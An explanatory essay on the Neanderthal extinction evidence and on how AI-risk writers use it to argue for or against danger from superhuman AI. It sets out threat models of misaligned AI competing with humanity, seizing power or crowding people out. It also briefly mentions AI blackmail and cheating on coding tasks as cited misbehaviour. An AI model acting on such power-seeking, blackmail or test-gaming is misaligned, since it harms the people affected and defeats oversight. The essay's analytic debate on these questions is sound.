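# Does the small cognitive gap between Neanderthals and Homo sapiens make superhuman AI look more dangerous or less?

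## What happened to the Neanderthals and how the AI argument uses it

Neanderthals were a kind of human who lived in Europe and western Asia, and as far east as the Altai Mountains of Siberia, for several hundred thousand years. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, a few thousand years after our own species, *Homo sapiens*, had spread into Europe. Researchers have long disagreed about why Neanderthals vanished while *Homo sapiens* spread. People who worry about artificial intelligence often cite the Neanderthals as an intelligent species that lost out to a more intelligent one. Evidence that the two species' minds differed little has made the example harder to interpret, and people now draw opposite lessons from it about the danger of AI.

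### Two kinds of human in Europe

Neanderthals are named after the Neander Valley in Germany, where quarry workers found a strange skull in 1856. According to Live Science's *Did modern humans wipe out the Neanderthals?*, researchers first thought Neanderthals were knuckle-dragging brutes, an idea based partly on a bad reconstruction of an old man with a spine deformed by arthritis. Researchers have since abandoned that view, because Neanderthals made sophisticated tools, buried their dead and wore feather and shell ornaments. They had sturdier bodies and larger faces than *Homo sapiens*, and long, low skulls instead of round ones.

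The Neanderthal and Homo sapiens lineages split about 500,000 years ago according to the Max Planck Society's *New timeline for Neandertal gene flow event* (2024), or between 600,000 and 800,000 years ago according to Live Science. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) dates Neanderthals from at least 430,000 to about 40,000 years ago. There were never many of them. Princeton University geneticists estimate their effective population size (roughly, the number of breeding adults that would account for the diversity in their DNA) at about 2,400, lower than an earlier estimate of 3,400, according to UNIAN's *Neanderthals Did Not Go Extinct Because of the Climate*. The actual population would have been larger.

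Smaller groups of *Homo sapiens* reached Europe before the migration that lasted. Djakovic, Key and Soressi (2022), in *Optimal linear estimation models predict 1400–2900 years of overlap*, treat the Aurignacian, a family of stone industries that begins about 42,000 years ago, as the sign of that later migration. At a cave in Ranis, Germany, Mylopotamitaki, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Homo sapiens reached the higher latitudes of Europe by 45,000 years ago*, identified 13 hominin bone fragments from their own dig and a 1930s excavation. They tested 11 for mitochondrial DNA, and all came from *Homo sapiens*. The older of the cave's two layers with stone tools dates to between 47,500 and 45,770 years ago.

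Those pioneers did not last either, whatever mental advantage they had as *Homo sapiens*. In *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture*, Sümer, Rougier and colleagues (2024) sequenced the Ranis people and a woman from Zlatý kůň in Czechia and found that they belonged to one population, with an effective size of around 300. That population contributed no detectable ancestry to any later people.

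A still earlier date depends on a single milk tooth from Grotte Mandrin, a rock shelter in south-eastern France, found in a layer between 56,800 and 51,700 years old. According to *The three waves*, a study of the period's stone industries, five layers with Neanderthal tools and teeth lie above it, which would mean that *Homo sapiens* came and went and Neanderthals then returned. Mylopotamitaki and colleagues accept this only conditionally, because nobody has dated the tooth directly or identified it from DNA.

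### How long they overlapped

The usual estimate is that the two species shared Europe for 2,600 to 5,400 years. It comes from a six-year Oxford project, led by Thomas Higham, that corrected for contamination in radiocarbon dating. Radiocarbon halves about every 5,570 years, so less than 1% of the original amount remains after 40,000 years. If just 1% of the carbon in a 40,000-year-old bone is modern, the bone will look about 7,000 years too young. According to the University of Oxford's *Neanderthals and modern humans ‘overlapped’ in Europe for up to 5,400 years* (2014), Higham's team removed this contamination with ultrafiltration, which purifies the collagen in bone, and obtained new dates for about 200 samples of bone, charcoal and shell from 40 sites between Russia and Spain.

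The team combined the dates with the order of the layers at each site in a statistical model that gives a range of probable dates for each event. The Mousterian, the stone industry that archaeologists associate with Neanderthals, ended between 41,030 and 39,260 years ago, with 95% probability. The team dated the arrival of *Homo sapiens* by the Uluzzian, an Italian industry about 45,000 years old, because researchers had identified teeth from one Uluzzian site, the Grotta del Cavallo, as *Homo sapiens*. The 2,600 to 5,400 years is the interval between the two events, including the uncertainty in both.

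That figure covers the whole continent. Higham's team found that Neanderthals disappeared at different times in different regions, and found no evidence that the two species lived close together. In any one valley, they may have overlapped for a much shorter time, or not at all.

Later work has pushed the estimate in both directions. Laboratories need a calibration curve to turn radiocarbon measurements into calendar years, and the current curve, IntCal20, shows that the radiocarbon clock ran almost twice as fast as it should have between 48,000 and 40,000 years ago. This squeezes many dates together and suggests a quicker transition. Djakovic and colleagues used the new curve to recalibrate 66 dates from France, northern Spain and Belgium. Excavators almost never find the very first or last trace of anything, a problem that better chemistry cannot solve, so they also used optimal linear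 estimation, which uses the spacing between known dates to estimate how far beyond them the true beginning or end probably lies. This method puts the lasting arrival of *Homo sapiens* in France and northern Spain at about 42,500 years ago. It puts the end of the region's Neanderthals between about 40,900 and 39,800 years ago, depending on whether the estimate is based on their bones or on the last industry that most specialists credit to them.

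For the continent as a whole, finds such as Ranis stretch the overlap, and the Mandrin tooth would stretch it a great deal further.

| Where, and from what starting point | Length of overlap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, from the Uluzzian | 2,600–5,400 years | University of Oxford |
| France and northern Spain, from the lasting arrival | 1,400–2,900 years | Djakovic and colleagues |
| Europe, from the pioneers of about 45,000 years ago or earlier | at least 5,000 years | Sümer and colleagues |
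| Europe, if the Mandrin tooth holds up | upwards of 14,000 years | Djakovic and colleagues |

The regional figure better shows how quickly Neanderthals disappeared once *Homo sapiens* had settled permanently, while the continental figures better show how long Neanderthals survived while *Homo sapiens* lived somewhere in Europe. Some accounts, including Live Science's, say Neanderthals survived in southern Spain until 37,000 years ago or later. Higham's team tried to confirm the late dates from that region but could not, and suspected contamination.

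### Extinction or absorption

The two species also had children together. Most people with ancestry from outside Africa carry 1 to 2% Neanderthal DNA according to the Max Planck Society, or 2 to 3% according to Sümer and colleagues. Geneticists can date the mixing from the length of the Neanderthal stretches, which get shorter as each generation shuffles the DNA it inherits. In *Neanderthal ancestry through time*, Iasi, Chintalapati and colleagues (2024) used this method on more than 300 ancient and present-day genomes. They traced nearly all the Neanderthal DNA to one extended period of interbreeding that began about 50,000 years ago and lasted about 7,000 years. Sümer and colleagues date the shared episode to between 49,000 and 45,000 years ago.

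Gene flow between Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* looks oddly one-sided. As Bossoms Mesa and colleagues point out, all 13 *Homo sapiens* genomes from Eurasia that are more than 40,000 years old contain Neanderthal DNA, and four of those people had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to ten generations back. Yet nuclear DNA has been recovered from 16 Neanderthals who lived in roughly the last 10,000 years before their extinction, and none of them had a recent *Homo sapiens* ancestor. Perhaps the children of mixed couples grew up mainly in *Homo sapiens* groups, or perhaps Neanderthals were so widespread when the mixing happened that it affected only a few local bands.

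This is why both "extinction" and "absorption" are used. "Extinction" is right in that no separate Neanderthal population exists any more, though Higham himself says they are "not completely extinct", since some of their genes live on. "Absorption", or "assimilation", can mean only that some genes survived, but some researchers use it for the stronger claim that interbreeding ended the Neanderthals, as a small population mated into a much larger one. This is called genetic swamping. Surviving DNA proves that the two groups interbred, but it would be there whether or not interbreeding ended the Neanderthals. The one-sided pattern makes swamping hard to accept as the full explanation in Belgium and France, where most of the newly sequenced late Neanderthals lived, unless the mixed children really did all leave. "Replacement" doesn't specify the cause. It means that Neanderthals disappeared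 as a separate population while *Homo sapiens* spread, whether through competition, violence, absorption or chance.

### What might have caused it

Specialists have proposed over a dozen causes. The main ones are these:

- *Homo sapiens* had better minds, for planning, memory or language, and won the contest for the same food and land.
- *Homo sapiens* had better technology, such as weapons that worked at a distance and warmer clothing.
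- Neanderthals were so few and so scattered that a run of bad luck in births and deaths, or a shortage of mates, could finish them off.
- An unstable climate, perhaps with a great volcanic eruption in Italy on top, cut their food supply faster than they could recover.
- *Homo sapiens* brought diseases to which Neanderthals had no immunity.
- Inbreeding in small groups left Neanderthals with more harmful genes and fewer healthy children.
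- The larger *Homo sapiens* population absorbed them.

Several of these explanations can be true together, and the evidence for some has changed recently. On climate, Marco Vidal-Cordasco of the University of Cantabria and his colleagues simulated Europe between 55,000 and 27,000 years ago, and Neanderthals survived in 98% of runs when *Homo sapiens* numbers stayed low, according to Infobae's *Cómo el Homo sapiens habría sellado el destino de los neandertales* (2026). On inbreeding, two genetic studies from 2026 point to different conclusions. Cosimo Posth's group at Tübingen found that nearly all late European Neanderthals descended from one maternal lineage and that their diversity was lowest about 42,000 years ago, which Posth thinks might have played a role, as reported in Live Science's *'Major disruption in Neanderthal history'*. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found no increase in harmful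 variants over time. Their study tests the inbreeding explanation more directly, because harmful variants sit mostly in the nuclear DNA they examined, while Posth's group used mitochondrial DNA, which is inherited only from the mother.

*An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology* (Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt, 2021) reports how 216 specialists, as of 2020, scored eleven possible causes of the Neanderthals' disappearance from 0 to 6. Small population size came first with an average of 4.44. A cognitive advantage for *Homo sapiens* came tenth with 2.19, ahead only of differences in body build, though the answers on cognition were among the most divided. Absorption was not on the list, but two respondents wrote it in. A poll is weak evidence about what happened 40,000 years ago, but this one shows that most of the field gives a low rating to the explanation the AI comparison relies on.

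Mathematical models of the replacement represent a competitive cause as a selective advantage, *s*, which is the proportion by which one population outgrows the other in each generation. Researchers use neutral models, which set *s* to zero, to test whether migration and chance alone could have caused the replacement.

### The comparison with AI

In its simplest form, the AI argument is that *Homo sapiens* was cleverer than the Neanderthals, who are now gone, and that humanity could disappear too because companies are trying to build machines cleverer than *Homo sapiens*.

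Superhuman AI means systems that outperform the best humans at most of the mental tasks that matter for power. The worry is greatest for misaligned AI, a system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would not endorse. Such a system could be dangerous without hating people. In the Cantabrian simulations, population growth and competition for the same resources were enough for *Homo sapiens* to displace the Neanderthals without attacking them directly.

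The comparison with AI was easier to make when people thought Neanderthals were much less intelligent than modern humans. It became harder in April 2026, when the anthropologist Tom Schoenemann and his colleagues argued from brain anatomy that any average cognitive gap between the two populations was slight. In Scientific American's *Neanderthals may have been just as smart as modern human peers*, Schoenemann doubts that anyone would notice a difference if Neanderthals were alive today, and suspects that they merged into the larger population. Naomichi Ogihara of the University of Tokyo, who worked on an earlier study that did find a difference in the brain, agrees that this merging played a part. But he thinks a full explanation of their disappearance still needs a gap in intelligence, however tiny, since a small average difference can matter over many generations.

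Neither Ogihara nor Schoenemann was discussing AI, but the same finding has opposite implications for it depending on which of them is right. If Ogihara is right, a slight edge helped to remove a whole species, so a vast one should be overwhelming (the small-edge argument). If Schoenemann is right, the two species' minds were too alike to explain the replacement, so the case is weak evidence about gaps in intelligence (the near-equality argument). A third explanation, shared knowledge, is that *Homo sapiens* prevailed because its populations were larger and better connected, and so kept and spread more know-how. Its implications for AI depend on whether one thinks of an AI as a single clever individual or as a large population that shares everything it learns.

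Much of the confusion comes from running three questions together.

The cognitive gap between Neanderthals and Homo sapiens was small according to both the small-edge and near-equality arguments. Skulls, genes and artefacts are evidence of its size, but a new measurement that only confirms a small gap cannot decide between the two arguments.

The two arguments disagree about whether the cognitive gap caused the Neanderthals' disappearance. Answering that takes evidence beyond the size of the gap, such as the dates of the overlap, the sizes of the two populations, and whether a small selective advantage could have led to replacement in a couple of thousand years. Someone could believe the gap was fairly large and still think population size decided the outcome.

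Even if a cognitive advantage did cause the Neanderthals' disappearance, that wouldn't show what a much larger gap would do, because the Neanderthals are a single case with a small gap. Applying their case to superhuman AI requires a further assumption about how advantage grows as the gap widens. Someone who thinks intelligence had nothing to do with the Neanderthals' disappearance can still fear a machine far cleverer than any human for other reasons.

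## The case that a small edge was enough, so a large one would be overwhelming

The small-edge argument treats the Neanderthals' disappearance as a rough measurement of how much cognitive advantage one population needs to replace another. People usually put the argument in a sentence or two, which hides how many separate claims it contains. In its strongest form it has five premises:

1. The cognitive gap between Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* was small.
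2. That gap caused the replacement. Other things may have contributed, but if the two species had been equally able, the Neanderthals would not have disappeared when they did.
3. The replacement was complete, in that no separate Neanderthal population survived.
4. Other things being equal, a larger cognitive gap does at least as much as a smaller one.
5. Superhuman AI would open a far larger gap between itself and humans than the one between *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals.

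It follows that humanity would be at least as vulnerable to a superhuman AI that competed with it as the Neanderthals were to *Homo sapiens*. The two species competed for the same land and food, so the comparison applies to a misaligned AI that competed for the land and energy people depend on, but not to an AI that shared our goals.

The conclusion would follow even if the gap had been wide, as long as AI's advantage over people were wider. If the gap was small, a machine only modestly better than people would have a bigger advantage than *Homo sapiens* had over Neanderthals. But a smaller gap is also less likely to have caused the Neanderthals' replacement, which is the starting point of the near-equality argument.

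### What people have compared AI with

The best-known passage of this kind is in the preface to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws, Bostrom writes, but people have cleverer brains. This "modest advantage in general intelligence" led people to develop language, technology and complex social organisation, and it "compounded over time" as each generation built on what earlier ones had achieved. Machines that surpassed human brains, he argues, would put people in the position of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves.

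The advantage Bostrom calls modest is the one humans have over other animals. The gap between people and gorillas is much wider than any gap Schoenemann or Ogihara has in mind between people and Neanderthals. Bostrom's passage supports the idea that intelligence brings power and that its effects accumulate, but it isn't evidence of how small an edge can be and still matter.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns for limits on AI, also argues from what humans have done to other species in general. According to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Expert says that AI could wipe out the human race* (2023), he told the Swedish broadcaster SVT that people had already exterminated about half of the other species on Earth, and that "because we were smarter, they had no control". The article gives no source for that figure. In an essay for TIME, *The 'Don't Look Up'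 Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) attributed the danger to competence, not malice.

In The World's 2025 radio interview *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*, the speaker compared people facing superintelligence to lions, which cannot foresee human tricks or understand a rifle. The speaker also compared them to a black rhino that humans drove to extinction although it was much stronger than they were. (This was presumably the western black rhino, an African subspecies, though the speaker called it North American.) The speaker wanted listeners to think of superintelligence as "a new robot species" rather than another technology like the internet.

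*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) comes closer to a small-edge argument than any other widely read book. Yudkowsky and Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on superintelligence, write in the first chapter that small differences in how long human groups have spent accumulating technology turn into military advantages as stark as "We have guns and they do not". They think the difference in power between species is even greater, and mention that people now have to protect chimpanzees from accidental extinction.

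The guns are a good example of a small head start in time that became decisive. Two equally clever groups could end up in the same position, so the example fits the shared-knowledge explanation at least as well as the small-edge argument.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not mention Neanderthals in that chapter, and they write that humanity has so far had "no competitors for our special power". Neanderthals, who hunted in the same regions as Homo sapiens, are the obvious candidate.

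Contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good, have made the comparison with Neanderthals directly. One commented on *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, a post about the large mammals that died out soon after people reached new continents. The commenter points out that humans are the last survivors of perhaps a dozen upright, highly social species, and writes that we took some useful genes from the Neanderthals before driving them extinct. If advanced AI comes to compete with us ecologically, the commenter expects us to die out as *Ardipithecus*, *Paranthropus* and *Homo habilis* did.

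Those three are poor examples of what *Homo sapiens* can do, because all of them vanished long before *Homo sapiens* existed. At most they show that hominin lineages often die out while related ones carry on. Neanderthals are a better example, and a more alarming one than gorillas or lions. They lived much as *Homo sapiens* did, so the two species had more to compete over than people and gorillas have. They also died out, whereas gorillas and lions, though at our mercy, still exist.

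### Why fighting back was not enough

The most developed argument based on the Neanderthals is also a forum comment, posted under *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The essay examines when an AI would have reason to try to take over the world. Carlsmith thinks the classic case for AI catastrophe depends heavily on the assumption that some AIs will be able to take over very easily, by many different routes. An AI with worse odds would have to consider how bad failure would be and how much it would gain over its best peaceful option.

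One reader went further than Carlsmith and gave reasons to expect that AIs would not resort to violence. If powerful agents with different values had a standing incentive to overthrow each other, this reader argued, history would contain far more violent takeovers than it does. A second reader answered that the same grounds for optimism would have applied to the Neanderthals:

- Violence against Neanderthals was costly, because they had every reason to fight back and the fighting could escalate.
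- Peaceful trade was possible and might have avoided those risks.
- *Homo sapiens* had no central command, and its groups probably often fought each other.

The Neanderthals disappeared anyway. The second reader saw two further parallels. AIs might compete with people for land, energy and other resources, and their population might be much larger than ours and grow faster, as that of *Homo sapiens* probably did compared with the Neanderthals'. This reader called the analogy imperfect and offered it as one reason among several. The first reader replied that the analogy shows only that a less intelligent population sometimes dies out, not that it does by default.

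The argument is sound as a counterexample if *Homo sapiens* caused the Neanderthals' disappearance, which the second reader assumes. It would then show that deterrence, trade and divided leadership do not always save a population, though not how often they fail.

It also depends on those protections having had a chance to work. The two species met often enough to interbreed, but they may rarely have lived close together. Bands that seldom met had little trade to lose and little reason to fear violence from each other.

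All this matters less if *Homo sapiens* replaced the Neanderthals simply through faster population growth, as in the Cantabrian simulations. The ability to fight back deters an attacker, but it does nothing about a neighbour who has more surviving children and needs more game to feed them. The corresponding danger from AI would be an economy in which machines gradually took up the land and power that people need, without any fighting.

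That danger differs from the one Carlsmith concentrates on, in which an AI deliberately chooses a plan because it expects the plan to lead to takeover. As far as anyone knows, no band of *Homo sapiens* planned to end the Neanderthals, so the case is a better precedent for people losing out to AI without anyone intending it than for a deliberate takeover.

### How a slight edge could grow

None of this explains how a difference too small to notice in conversation could end in the disappearance of a whole population. Advocates of the small-edge argument can answer with the compounding that Bostrom describes. Applied to two groups of hunter-gatherers, it would work like this:

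1. People in one group learn slightly faster, or teach slightly more accurately.
2. The group therefore loses less of its know-how when its members die, and the total builds up.
3. Better know-how about hunting, clothing and shelter keeps more people alive.
4. More people have more ideas, which adds to the know-how the group can pass on, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose a group of constant size invents an amount *a* of new know-how in each generation and passes on a share *r* of what it already had. Its stock of know-how settles at the level where inventions just replace losses, which is *a* / (1 − *r*). Nobody knows the real rates, so the percentages here are invented. If the group passes on 95%, the stock settles at 20 times *a*. If it passes on 96%, the stock settles at 25 times *a*, which is a quarter more.

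That calculation stops at the second step. If population also rises in proportion to know-how, each group's inventions always add 5% to its stock. The group that passes on 95% of its know-how then stays the same size, because it gains exactly what it loses, while the group that passes on 96% grows by 1% per generation in both know-how and people. In the population models, this is a selective advantage *s* of 0.01. After 100 generations, or about 2,500 years, the growing group is 2.7 times its original size, and after 500 generations it is about 145 times as large.

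Real hunter-gatherers would run out of land and game long before they had multiplied 145 times. Once the land was full, extra people on one side would have to live off hunting grounds that the other side was using, so further growth would put the two groups in competition.

Commenters on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, trace human power to much the same cycle. One summarises the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, in which better ways of preparing food allowed stomachs to shrink and brains to grow, and the bigger brains made people better at learning from each other. The cycle can also reverse, and Henrich describes societies that lost the ability to make complex things such as boats after they became isolated and fell below a critical size. Neanderthals were so few and scattered that they would have faced the same risk.

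There is a serious objection about timing. Another reader in that discussion quotes the writer David Chapman, who says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years and began to accumulate technologies that greatly increased their power only a few thousand years ago. If Chapman is right, the cycle had barely begun when the Neanderthals disappeared some 40,000 years ago.

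Henrich's admirer replies to a similar doubt that even the earliest *Homo sapiens* depended on learned skills such as cooking and grinding food. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks early humans had no real culture, but it gives less support to the small-edge argument, because Neanderthals had learned skills too. The cycle was probably running in both species, and the argument works only if it ran faster in one of them.

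For AI, every step of the cycle could be quicker. Bostrom (2009), in a short essay also called *Superintelligence*, points out that people can easily copy a machine intelligence, and that each copy can begin with all the knowledge its predecessors gathered. In the arithmetic above, that means an *r* of 100%, so know-how would keep accumulating instead of levelling off. New members of the population would also arrive sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares note that it takes twenty years or longer to raise a human and teach them a tiny fraction of what humanity knows. They accept that machines improving themselves would eventually run into physical limits. The supply of chips and electricity would limit the number of AI copies, as land and game limited the number of hunters.

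### What the argument depends on most

Three of the five premises are fairly secure. Both sides accept that the gap was small. Nobody disputes that the Neanderthals no longer exist as a separate population, although the replacement would look much gentler if Homo sapiens absorbed most of them.

The premise that the gap between humans and superhuman AI would be large is close to true by definition. If Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* differed only slightly in average ability, the two groups overlapped heavily, and many Neanderthals must have been cleverer than many *Homo sapiens*. But no human would outperform a superhuman AI at most of the tasks that matter for power. Whether anyone will build such an AI is a separate question.

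Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that a machine could think like a human but 10,000 times faster, even if it took 1,000 transistor operations to do the work of one neuron firing. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while fast neurons fire about a hundred times. Bostrom's 2009 essay puts an artificial neuron at a million times the speed of a biological one, without allowing for extra operations per firing. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that human brains are unlikely to be near any practical ceiling on intelligence, since most people, with a hundred billion neurons, struggle to multiply three-digit numbers in their heads. Nobody can convert these comparisons of hardware and single skills into the standard deviations that researchers would use to measure a gap between two human populations.

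Most of the argument rests on the two remaining premises, that the cognitive gap caused Homo sapiens to replace Neanderthals and that the effects of a gap grow with its size.

Compounding makes a cognitive cause possible without making it likely. On this account, Neanderthals faced more people with more know-how. A slight difference in learning could have started the process, but so could a larger homeland or a few centuries of plentiful game. Once the numbers were unequal, the process would have continued in the same way whatever had started it. Proof that *Homo sapiens* won by compounding would therefore not show that their initial advantage came from better minds.

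The argument also depends on what it means to say the edge caused the extinction. If it made the difference only because the Neanderthals were already few, scattered and short of mates, the lesson would be that a slight advantage can finish off a population close to extinction. More than eight billion people are alive now, so that lesson is of limited use for thinking about AI. The small-edge argument is much stronger if Neanderthals would otherwise have survived, as they nearly always did in the Cantabrian runs where *Homo sapiens* numbers stayed low. But those runs varied how many *Homo sapiens* there were, not how clever they were.

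The assumption that a larger gap has at least as much effect as a small one predicts only a replacement like that of the Neanderthals, which took more than a thousand years even within one region. A danger on that timescale would hardly be urgent. The claim that a large gap would be overwhelming needs the stronger assumption that replacement becomes faster and more certain as the gap widens. The Neanderthal case is not evidence for or against that assumption, because it is a single case with one small gap.

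Even the weak form has exceptions, which is why it needs the words "other things being equal". *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity* points out that Africa lost far fewer of its large mammals than other continents, probably because those mammals had evolved alongside people. The difference in intelligence between humans and elephants in Africa was no smaller than the one between humans and mammoths in Siberia. Dogs did very well living with a cleverer species. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that chimpanzees do not dominate leopards, so being cleverer may count for little below some threshold.

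Advocates can reply that AI would be well past any such threshold. But they expect it to act quickly because, in their view, machines can copy themselves, keep everything they learn and think very fast, and the strength of those reasons doesn't depend on what happened to the Neanderthals.

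## The case that near-equal minds make intelligence an unlikely cause

People who make the near-equality argument reject the idea that the cognitive gap caused the replacement. When two groups barely differ in one respect but meet completely different fates, it makes sense to look first for other differences.

Neanderthals and Homo sapiens differed in many ways besides intelligence, including population size, body build and perhaps immunity to disease. Schoenemann's work on brains and a 2014 review of the archaeology both suggest that the mental difference was slight. Some of the other differences could have compounded over generations, just as a small mental edge is supposed to have done. If intelligence was one of the smaller differences and no more likely to compound than the others, it is unlikely to be the main cause of the Neanderthals' disappearance. In that case, their disappearance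 is poor evidence of what a gap in intelligence does.

Suppose, for illustration, that *Homo sapiens* scored a fifth of a standard deviation, or 3 IQ points, higher than Neanderthals on average, and that ability in both species followed a bell curve with the same spread. A randomly chosen *Homo sapiens* would then be more able than a randomly chosen Neanderthal about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

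The small size of the gap does not rule out intelligence as a cause, since small advantages can compound and some poisons kill in tiny doses. But a doctor who hears that a tiny dose had an enormous effect will usually suspect a confounder, another factor that accompanies the supposed cause and affects the outcome by itself.

### A large effect from a dummy pill

The Coronary Drug Project, a trial of heart drugs, enrolled 8,341 men between 1966 and 1969 who had already had a heart attack, and gave 2,787 of them a placebo. In 1980, researchers found that the men who had reliably taken their placebo were much more likely to be alive than those who had not. *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2018) gives the gap in five-year survival as 10.9 percentage points before adjustment. The drugs made far less difference. Over five years, 20.9% of the men on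 placebo died, against 20.0% on clofibrate and 21.2% on niacin.

The most likely explanation is that men in failing health were the ones who stopped taking their pills. The 1980 researchers adjusted for several signs of poor health, but the gap remained. Murray and Hernán also adjusted for changes in the men's health during the trial, using records of symptoms, medicines and test results from visits every four months. In their main analysis the gap fell to 0.01 points, and in other versions it ranged from −0.7 to 4.5. The estimates are imprecise (the 95% interval for the main one runs from about −12 to 13), but most of the apparent effect disappeared.

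Studies of flu vaccination show how to detect a confounder without measuring it. Healthier old people may be more likely to get vaccinated, which makes the vaccine look more effective than it is. A flu vaccine cannot prevent flu deaths in months when the virus is hardly circulating, so any apparent benefit in those months must come from something else. Remschmidt, Wichmann and Harder (2015), in *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias*, reviewed 23 studies with off-season figures. Nine showed a significant off-season benefit even after adjustment for other differences between the groups. *Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Elderly Based on Administrative Databases*, which covered about 140,000 older people in Manitoba, Canada, reports an apparent benefit that was higher before the flu season began.

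To test whether intelligence explains the Neanderthals' disappearance, we can look for a population that disappeared even though its rivals had no better minds. The *Homo sapiens* pioneers of Ranis and Zlatý kůň come close, because they disappeared without belonging to the less intelligent species. So does the earlier band at Mandrin, if the tooth found there is confirmed as *Homo sapiens*. But these groups were probably tiny, and there is no evidence that a rival pushed them out.

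The flu studies also give a reason not to dismiss intelligence altogether. Because healthier people are more likely to get vaccinated, a raw comparison exaggerates the vaccine's effect, but that doesn't make the vaccine useless. Likewise, a confounder could explain most of what happened to the Neanderthals, and the difference in minds could still have contributed.

### "Sometimes" and "by default"

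The reader who doubted, under *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, that AIs would resort to violence was Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize. Erich Grunewald was the reader who answered him with the Neanderthals. In his reply, in July 2024, Barnett separated two claims:

- **The "sometimes" claim.** When two populations live alongside each other, the less intelligent one sometimes dies out through competition and violence with the more intelligent one.
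- **The "by default" claim.** The more intelligent population will generally develop goals that lead to the other's extinction, unless the two populations' values agree.

Barnett calls the "sometimes" claim "clearly true" and accepts the Neanderthals as support for it. He disputes the "by default" claim, which he describes as a popular view among effective altruists. Its supporters argue that almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and less interference, so a population with different aims will eventually take what the other needs. Yudkowsky and Soares hold a strong version of this view. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) summarise it as the claim that AIs with alien preferences, once more powerful than people, would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

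A single case can show that something sometimes happens, but showing that it happens by default would require counting how often populations of unequal intelligence have lived side by side and how often the less intelligent one died out. People cite the Neanderthals because they died out, which makes them a biased sample.

Barnett adds in brackets that he finds the evidence that Neanderthals were less intelligent "rather weak". This matters more than he acknowledges. If it is unclear whether Neanderthals were less intelligent, it is also unclear whether their extinction is an example of a less intelligent population dying out, so it supports neither claim. The "sometimes" claim would have to rest on other species that people have exterminated, which were clearly less intelligent.

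His own reasons for rejecting the "by default" claim have little to do with Neanderthals. An AI that wanted paperclips, in his example, could sell its services and buy a "gargantuan number" of them lawfully, while a war would be expensive and might fail. Even if conquest became cheap, he argues, it might not be worth it, because its gains over compromise could shrink too. He also doubts that all AIs would unite against all humans, and expects any future war of conquest to be between coalitions that include both. These arguments are about a world with markets, courts and property. Ice-age hunters had nothing comparable, so their history is a poor test of the arguments.

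### Neanderthals brought back to life

Barnett had already used Neanderthals in a thought experiment seven months earlier. *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?* (Barnett, 2023) asked members of the Effective Altruism Forum for the best written case that AI has a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this century. One user, titotal, wanted to know how AI would cause extinction, beyond being so clever that it automatically beat us. Another, Nick K., suggested a machine that was as persuasive as the most skilled politicians and could hold a million times as many conversations as a person.

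Barnett replied by asking readers to imagine that people had brought back the Neanderthals, engineered them to be smarter and stronger than us, and integrated them into society. Their numbers grow until they could clearly defeat the rest of humanity if they all joined forces. He would still doubt there was a substantial chance they would wipe us out, at least in the near to medium term, because they probably wouldn't want to, even if their values differed substantially from ours. He thinks it would be reasonable to ask anyone who predicted our extinction for a specific, plausible account of how it would happen, and just as reasonable to ask this about AI.

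The thought experiment is useful because it assumes the Neanderthals would win a war, which leaves only the question of whether they would start one. Barnett mentions "a number of reasons" why they would not but doesn't list them there. The costs and risks of war that he later described under Carlsmith's essay would fit.

However, this example depends heavily on its setting. These Neanderthals live among us, so they presumably have jobs, property and friends to lose. Their numbers grow gradually, which gives everyone time to notice trouble and respond. Barnett and colleagues make the same point with humans whose descendants are genetically enhanced over many generations, until they could easily defeat everyone else. People could correct mistakes at each intermediate stage. Perhaps most important, Neanderthals are human. They had children with our ancestors, and we can easily imagine them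 feeling affection and guilt much as we do.

The main dispute is whether AIs would be like that. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects AIs trained on human data to share most of our social and moral concepts. He and his Mechanize colleagues also argue that the misbehaviour Yudkowsky and Soares cite as evidence of alien drives, such as blackmail and cheating on coding tasks, is recognisably human. One commenter on their essay was not reassured, writing that people have many different preferences and that a single human who became superintelligent would also carry a high risk of disaster, probably because of selfish preferences.

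Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that Nick K. had written about taking over the world, not extinction. Greenblatt thought an AI takeover was reasonably likely, but that extinction was unlikely even if AI did take over. He said he would be "basically fine" with Neanderthals taking over. Barnett answered that titotal's original question had been about extinction.

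Greenblatt's other comments in the thread suggest why his relaxed view of Neanderthals does not carry over to machines. He guessed that a future run by aliens would be worth 50 to 90% as much as one run by humans, but that one run by AIs that had seized power would be worth only 10 to 30%, because he expects such AIs to use their power worse. Barnett suspected him of bias in favour of evolved, biological beings. Neither could measure these values, but the exchange shows that someone can accept Barnett's conclusion about Neanderthals and still fear AI.

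The thought experiment also has a gap, because it covers only whether the Neanderthals would want to kill us. Abler and more numerous neighbours could crowd us out without starting a war.

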